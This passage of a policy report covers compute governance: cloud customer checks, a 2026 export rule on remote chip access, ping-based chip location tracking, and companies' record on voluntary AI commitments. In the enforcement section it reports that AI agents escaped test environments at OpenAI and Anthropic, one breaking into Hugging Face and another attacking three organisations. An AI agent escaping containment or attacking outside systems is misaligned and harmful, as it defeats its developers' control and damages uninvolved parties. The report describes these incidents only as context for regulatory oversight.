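The Commerce proposal would have made providers hand over customers' names, payment details and IP addresses without any of these. BSA also thought some details of a training run might count as content. An agency cannot override an act of Congress with a regulation, so Commerce would have had to find an exception in the law or change the reporting duty.

One possible exception is the customer's consent. A provider could refuse to rent out a very large cluster unless the contract allowed it to report the customer's training run. BSA mentioned consent but did not think any of the exceptions fit the proposal as Commerce had written it.

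The act also restricts what providers may disclose voluntarily, so a cloud company that chose to report its customers to the government could break the law. It would need its customers' consent or a change in the law to protect firms that report.

The trade bodies also questioned Commerce's authority to require the identity checks. The proposal relied on a law that lets the president control transactions involving foreign interests in an emergency. CCIA argued that this law did not allow Commerce to regulate dealings between two Americans, which a requirement to check every customer would do. No court ruled on the argument.

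### The exemption they preferred

To get the exemption for an abuse deterrence programme (ADP), a provider would have needed to follow good security practices and have procedures for spotting and responding to warning signs of malicious activity. It would then have applied to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have decided whether the programme was good enough.

Large providers already did much of this. The joint letter listed practices that many of the associations' members had adopted, including analysing customers' behaviour, detecting and stopping suspicious activity, and responding quickly to incidents. A company with such systems could expect the exemption to spare it an expensive duty in return for little extra work. CCIA wanted Commerce to make the ADP its main method and argued that spending on identity checks would leave less money for better security.

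But the trade bodies did not trust Commerce's draft exemption. BSA and CCIA complained that the standards were vague and that Commerce had no deadline for deciding applications. A provider had no right of appeal, and Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time. CCIA also noted that the exemption did not cover the AI reports, so a provider would still have had to file them however good its security programme was.

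A simple example shows why the uncertainty mattered. Suppose that identity checks would cost a provider $10 million a year and that an ADP would cost $6 million more than it already spends on security. If Commerce refuses the exemption, the provider has to pay for both. With *p* as the chance of getting and keeping the exemption, the ADP is worth building only if:

6 + (1 − *p*) × 10 < 10

The chance has to be above 60%, but just over 10% is enough if the provider already has most of the systems and needs to spend only another $1 million.

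This may explain why the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are smaller, was less enthusiastic than CCIA. It thought the ADP would probably be a bigger burden than the identity checks. One warning sign providers had to consider was suspicious identity documents, which they would see only if they already collected them. The coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the proposal and develop good practices with the industry first, though it also signed the joint letter in favour of a stronger exemption.

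BSA suggested a more predictable process. A provider that met recognised standards, such as ISO cybersecurity certifications, would qualify for the exemption without applying, and Commerce could check its compliance later. If Commerce insisted on applications, BSA wanted a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. It also wanted applicants to be exempt while they waited for a decision.

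### BSA's offer on large training runs

BSA wrote that know-your-customer requirements for AI could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models, and it asked Commerce to handle them separately from the hacking rules.

Its alternative used the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Foreign customers with access to that much compute would report to the US government themselves, and the cloud provider would only check that they had done so. The provider would not have to collect information about the model or pass customer records to the government, which would avoid most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

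The law would still have bound the customer, so this was a lighter mandate, not a voluntary scheme. It resembles the enforcement role described earlier. A voluntary scheme could include the same check in its members' contracts at little cost to them.

BSA's offer was weak because nobody would check whether the report was true. A provider could compare the amount of compute in the report with its own billing records, but BSA did not propose this. The offer also did nothing to stop customers from splitting their work among several providers.

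The trade bodies differed most on how far Commerce should keep the identity checks, as the table shows.

| Source | Identity checks | ADP exemption | AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Keep them, but narrow them | Automatic for providers that meet recognised standards | Customers report themselves above 10^26 FLOP |
| CCIA | Rely mainly on the ADP instead | Clearer standards and a fairer process | Opposed as drafted |
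| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Withdraw the proposal | Agree good practices with industry first | Delay, and let providers rely on customers' declarations |
| Joint letter | Put more weight on the ADP | Strengthen it | Write a separate rule and consider limiting it to countries of concern |

### What became of the proposal

In February 2024, Gibson Dunn expected a final rule within months (*US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, 2024), but Commerce does not appear to have issued one. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the basis for the AI reports but left in place his own 2021 order, on which the identity checks were based.

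Industry opposition, the legal problems and the change of president may all have contributed to the delay, but the comments alone cannot show which mattered most. The delay also made the ADP exemption useless, so providers had no regulatory reason to go beyond their existing security work.

### California's rules for computing clusters

California came close to requiring cloud companies to check their customers in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to run the checks when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

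The operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, be able to shut down the customer's work promptly and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. These duties would have applied to American and foreign customers alike, so the operator would not have had to work out a customer's nationality.

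Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out large, expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but imposes no customer-check or shutdown duties on cluster operators. The omission suited the cloud companies, but that does not show that their lobbying caused it.

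### The November 2026 export rule

The federal government returned to customer checks through export controls. Commerce had long treated renting out computing power differently from shipping chips. The law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, which Commerce reaffirmed in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip without a licence could still rent one in another country.

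Some members of Congress wanted to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access to chips as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026. In November, Commerce used its existing powers to issue a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule.

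Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If an overseas data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. Commerce decides each application on its merits.

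Unlike the ADP, which is optional, the rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership from those countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000:

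12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is a low threshold. At 34% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about twelve years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than BSA's offer would have, but only those with the specified links to China or another listed country.

Compute in linked data centres counts towards the same total, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across connected sites. A customer might still stay below the threshold by renting fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators.

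The new rule addresses some of the objections from 2024. The earlier proposal applied to American providers and companies that resold their services, so foreign competitors could have attracted customers who disliked the checks. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that Commerce had planned to keep that proposal separate from the export regulations. The new rule applies to advanced American chips, so it also binds foreign cloud companies that use them. It covers only customers connected with particular countries, much as the joint letter had suggested for the AI reports. An operator has to know who controls the customer and how much compute the customer uses, but the licence requirement does not depend on how the customer trains its models.

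American companies also get some favourable treatment. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the transactions. A US hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

Data centres that were already serving the restricted customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence to continue. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the threshold and on how Commerce adds up compute across linked sites. Neither issue affects most American or European developers, because the new remote-access control does not cover their training runs, however large.

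## Why do chipmakers resist location tracking, and who would bear its cost?

Chipmakers resist location tracking mainly because they fear losing foreign customers. The engineering appears to be cheap, and a lawmaker says Nvidia has privately admitted that it could track its chips. Nvidia now offers its own tracking software, but until recently customers could decline to use it.

Tracking is meant to catch smugglers, who move chips into China. The November export rule deals instead with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The real number is uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed only a little over ten schemes, and nobody knows how many they missed. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor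 and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

### How a ping shows where a chip is

Ping-based location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the exchange. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

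Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. It could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China. Even from Hainan, China's southernmost province, about 2,000 km from Singapore, a reply would take at least 20 milliseconds. In case part of the route is by radio, a more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond. This raises the limit to 600 km, still far short of China.

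The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Pings from several servers narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

Someone trying to hide a chip's location can delay its reply but cannot speed it up. A delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that this would itself look suspicious. The chip's secret key is more vulnerable, because someone who copied it from a chip in Shenzhen could install it on a device in Singapore, which would then answer in the chip's place.

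The 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes locating chips by ping as much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data centre from a warehouse across town where chips are being held for smuggling. Pings also cannot locate a chip that is unplugged or offline. A chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead, but it may only be broken.

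### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a study of the ways to check where exported chips are. They compared five families of methods:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

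Feldgoise told Tavenner that only two of the location-tracking methods assessed, physical inspections and pings, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This result strongly favours pings over inspections, but it does not show whether either method is worth its cost.

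Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations. They would make smuggling more expensive by forcing smugglers to find ways around them, but how much smuggling this would deter is "unknowable". CSET sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. It recommends that the Department of Commerce initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

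### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that audits should be random, because operators who know when inspectors are coming can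 move the evidence.

The bill is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to join the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The House published this year's text on 8 December, with new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week.

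Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. If Commerce accepted inventory software as tracking, chipmakers could comply with a method that CSET considers insecure.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The SIA and another trade body, TechNet, had asked in an earlier letter for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

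Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral.

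Independent engineering opinion supports him, however. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware. A former Intel firmware engineer thought this would not take much work. Fewer than 500 servers could locate chips worldwide with good accuracy.

The Semiconductor Industry Association is right that nobody has tested a compulsory location-tracking system on this scale against determined smugglers. A trial on some exports would address that objection better than another review.

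### Security flaws and foreign customers

Nvidia's public argument has been about security. In August 2025, it wrote that its chips should not contain kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely, or back doors, which are hidden means of access. It warned that hackers could exploit both.

This is a good argument against kill switches, but Transformer points out that neither the bill nor ping-based tracking requires such features. A badly written update could still introduce a flaw, as any firmware update could, and a mandate would put the same code on many chips.

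Customers might also worry about surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that data-centre operators already monitor each chip's temperature and power use, and that these readings can reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location.

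These replies may not reassure foreign buyers, who have to trust both Nvidia and the US government. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees back doors and tracking as the same problem, because it could lose market share if either made overseas customers distrust its chips. That fear has some basis, since China summoned Nvidia's representatives in July 2025 over US tracking efforts and other alleged security risks in the company's H20 chip, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

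China is a special case, though, because tracking is meant to keep advanced chips out of the country. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. It matters more whether buyers in places such as the Gulf or South-East Asia would switch to untracked chips from another country, but the bill's opponents have not published an estimate of how many would.

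Some companies claim that tracking would increase sales. In June 2026, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. All three develop tracking technology, and their letter acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill, according to a Chinese-language Sputnik report (2026) on NBC's coverage. Their prediction is no better supported than the SIA's warning of lost exports.

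### Who would pay

Building a location-tracking system would cost Nvidia very little. Transformer reports an estimate of less than $1 million for the firmware, under 0.05% of what Nvidia earned in China last quarter. The servers and staff to run the system would cost more but still be a minor expense for a company of Nvidia's size. Customers would have to install updates and explain false alarms, and the Commerce Department would need investigators to follow up on leads from the system.

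Lost sales could be far more expensive, and some of them would be sales to smugglers. Nvidia gets paid for a chip even if a reseller later sends it to China. If the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips sold for $30,000 each, an assumed price, they brought in:

450,000 × $30,000 = $13.5 billion

Effective tracking would put part of that revenue at risk, though less of it while other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

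Tracking would also give Nvidia knowledge it might prefer not to have. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. A company that receives an alert about a missing chip can no longer say it has no evidence of diversion, and under the bill it might have to report the missing chip. Customer checks would create the same kind of new exposure for a cloud company.

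### Nvidia's optional software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its chips across a customer's data centres. The service is optional, and customers install it themselves. A program on their servers sends readings to a dashboard hosted by Nvidia, where they can look for faults and wasted power.

The software can also help locate chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that it combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Faisal adds that it can track processors for US government audits, so people other than the customer may see the results.

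By the end of November 2026, nearly a year after the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken to China in two years. The total does not show how many of the monitored chips are in countries that smugglers use.

For an honest customer, the software is worth having if it catches faults early, and it might help to satisfy an auditor. A smuggler would also benefit from catching faults, but has much more to lose from being tracked. Suppose that monitoring saves any owner $100 per chip per year, and that a smuggler can make an extra $10,000 by moving a chip to China. If monitoring raises the chance of being caught before the chip is moved by 50 percentage points, turning it on saves the smuggler $100 but costs an expected $5,000. An optional tool will therefore mostly track chips that nobody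 planned to smuggle.

Low adoption also protects the smugglers, because refusing the software doesn't make them stand out. Imagine 100 customers, of whom five are smugglers who never install it:

| Honest customers who install it | Customers without it | Share of those who are smugglers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5 | 6% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 5.95 | 84% |

The numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages. An investigator learns almost nothing from a customer's refusal when adoption is 10%, but has good reason to visit a customer who refuses when it is 99%.

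On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips (neoclouds) to use the software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a reported requirement that cloud providers join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, which gives neoclouds a further reason to agree. Nvidia also announced a new head of compliance, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

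The scheme is still voluntary for Nvidia, though no longer for those customers, because no law forced the company to impose the requirement and it could relax it later. Nvidia announced the requirement three days before Huang's Senate hearing, while Congress was preparing to mandate tracking. The timing suggests that political pressure played a part, particularly as Nvidia had fought other chip legislation, including a proposal to give US buyers priority.

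The requirement applies to some of the companies that would have been least likely to volunteer, but Nvidia has not said when it will start. It also does little to stop resellers from diverting chips before they reach a neocloud, because nobody will have installed the software yet. Firmware that came with the chip and checked its location whenever it went online would track the chip over more of its route.

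## Do companies keep the voluntary AI commitments they sign?

Companies tend to keep the parts of their voluntary AI commitments that are easy or that already suit their business. Outsiders often cannot tell whether companies keep harder promises, such as protecting their models from theft. The best evidence comes from the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and from the European Union's 2025 code of practice. Most of the firms that a voluntary compute scheme would need have signed at least two of these, though none of the three is itself such a scheme.

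### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed eight voluntary White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and label AI-generated images and sound. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

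Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to draw up 30 yes-or-no indicators. Weight security, for example, has three: cybersecurity for the weights, an insider-threat detection programme, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

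A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The companies scored about 54% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

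Weight security had the lowest average, 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two of the three points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each. The other eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) ≈ 17%

Another passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, which does not fit the company scores.

High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them did not make image or audio models and so had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

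### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or done the work without publishing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

Companies may be especially inclined to stay silent about weight security, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own, so they had less to protect. Wang and colleagues still think companies could disclose more, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators. The 17% therefore measures how much the public can confirm, and the companies' real security may be much better.

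A compute scheme could have the same problem. A cloud company might promise to protect its customers' models and then refuse, for good security reasons, to explain how. An outside auditor could check the protections in confidence, much as auditors inspect plants that apply for ISO 14001 certification.

The scores also do not show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but more careful companies may have been more likely to join. Separating the effects of signing or joining from existing differences between companies would require scores from before July 2023,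 which the study does not have.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considers intolerable and how it will avoid them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds. The law firm Freshfields noted that companies had to publish their thresholds before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

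Many companies missed the deadline for publishing a framework, a commitment that is easy to check. Nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. METR counted twelve companies as having published, including xAI, which had issued only a draft.

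The largest American firms did publish frameworks, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are all on METR's list. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments cannot have prompted them all. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the twelve appeared in 2025, so the deadline probably led some companies to publish sooner.

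It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria informed by risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

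Companies can also revise their frameworks. By early 2026, Google's had reached version 3.0 and Meta's version 1.1, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A revision may reflect better evidence about a risk, but a company can also relax a threshold that its next model is about to cross, without anyone's approval. Assessing whether a company keeps its commitments therefore means comparing the old and new versions as well as checking whether it followed the current one.

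### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that covers, among other things, developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers can use the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Unlike the abuse deterrence programme in the US cloud proposal, the code does not exempt anyone from a legal duty. A developer that refuses to sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

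Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

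A developer could reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 90 days with about 3,800 H100 chips, while reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the revoked US executive order in the same time would take about 38,000.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than it offers developers that prove compliance in other ways. It has also accepted that signatories may need time to carry out some measures, such as those on cybersecurity. Developers that refuse to sign might face closer scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

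The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and Nvidia are not on the list.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company would probably sign, and he welcomed the chance to deal directly with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

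Meta and the Commission thus disagreed about whether signing would make a developer's legal position clearer. Their disagreement can be written as a version of the participation condition. Let *k* be the cost of proving compliance without the code, *s* the cost of proving it through the code, and *x* the cost of any measures in the code that the law does not require. Signing is worthwhile if:

*k* − *s* > *x*

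The Commission argues that *k* − *s* is large, while Meta argues that *x* is large. Without figures for these costs, it is difficult to say who was right. The answer may also differ between companies, since a firm with a large legal department might have a lower *k*.

Meta is still subject to the Act. It has released some models with open weights, but the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most advanced ones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

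Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU AI Act's Code of Practice. It supported that chapter but called other requirements harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overbroad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety*. This is mildly encouraging for compute governance, because the chapter xAI signed is tied to a compute threshold. It also shows that dividing a scheme into parts can let a company with one strong objection accept the rest.

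### Enforcement in late 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

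According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office expected developers to have signed the code or found another way to comply, and it asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions.

In October, the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from test environments at both companies. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three other organisations. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office had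 the legal power to demand more, whereas the researchers who scored the White House commitments had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

As of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies have signed the whole code, but the incidents do not prove that either broke it. The Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during testing. The Commission might still argue that the companies did not properly assess the risks of their internal research.

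The Commission also has limited resources. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The procedural rules for fines were still in draft in October, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026).

### Rewards, checks and penalties

The EU code differs from the other two mainly because there is a law behind it.

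| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Goodwill | Goodwill | Easier proof of compliance and more legal certainty |
| Verification | No official checks | Companies publish frameworks, but nobody officially checks whether they follow them | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| Penalty | Criticism | Criticism | None for refusing to sign; fines for breaking the Act |

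It is too early to say whether the legal backing improves companies' conduct. Enforcement has barely begun, and nobody has scored companies' compliance with the code as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. A fair comparison would also have to separate the code's effect from the Act's, because developers that refused to sign the code must still obey the Act.

### Signing compared with conduct

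Seven companies signed all three: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table compares them with Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

| Company | White House score | Points for weight security | Seoul framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 of 3 | Published | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 of 3 | Published | Signed |
| Google | 77% | 1 of 3 | Published | Signed |
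| Microsoft | 73% | 2 of 3 | Published | Signed |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 of 3 | Published | Signed |
| Meta | 67% | 0 of 3 | Published | Refused |
| IBM | 53% | 0 of 3 | Summary of existing practices | Signed |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0 of 3 | Published | Not listed |
| Cohere | 43% | 0 of 3 | Published | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | – | Draft on METR's list | One chapter |

Signing a voluntary commitment is a weak predictor of a company's later conduct. Seven companies signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and their scores on the White House commitments range from 43% to 83%. IBM signed all three but did not publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. Meta refused to sign the EU code, yet it published its Seoul framework and scored higher on the White House commitments than IBM or Cohere.

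Signing is better evidence of how burdensome a company expects a commitment to be than of whether it will keep it. Meta signed two pledges that carried no penalty but not the EU code, which is connected to an enforceable law. When nobody checks a pledge, a company can do less than it promised without much risk. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the EU code, so the prospect of enforcement does not deter every large firm. They may have signed because the EU's AI Act would bind them anyway and the code looked like the easier way to comply.

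### Which promises concern compute?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether companies would keep a promise about compute. The White House and Seoul commitments did not include any promise by cloud companies to check customers, report large training runs or help track chips, and none of the 30 indicators in the White House study mentions compute. A 2026 pledge on data centres covers their electricity supply, not how customers use the chips.

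The promise to protect model weights, which companies made to the White House and again in Seoul, is the voluntary commitment closest to compute governance. The companies promised to protect their own models, while a compute provider acting as a securer would also have to protect its customers' models. There is also less public evidence that companies have kept this promise than there is for any of the others.

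The Seoul frameworks mostly depend on what a model can do. If tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the company has to add safeguards. Amazon's framework, for example, sets thresholds for abilities such as offensive hacking. A cloud company can't use such thresholds to decide how to handle a customer that rents 40,000 chips to train a model nobody has tested yet.

The EU rules use a compute threshold, but they require the developer to report, and the cloud company that supplied the chips does not have to confirm the developer's figure. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other groups warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute use.

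Cloud companies could check those figures against their billing records with the customer's consent, as they could have under BSA's offer. This would work only for developers that rent their compute.

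## Would privileged access to chips, power and permits persuade them?

Governments can offer large technology firms things that are hard to buy, such as permission to export advanced chips, priority in the queue for those chips, a quick connection to the electricity grid, and land for data centres. Preferential allocation means giving a scheme's members earlier, easier or larger access to something scarce. Its value enters the participation condition as *B*, the term for privileged treatment, which was zero in the earlier worked example.

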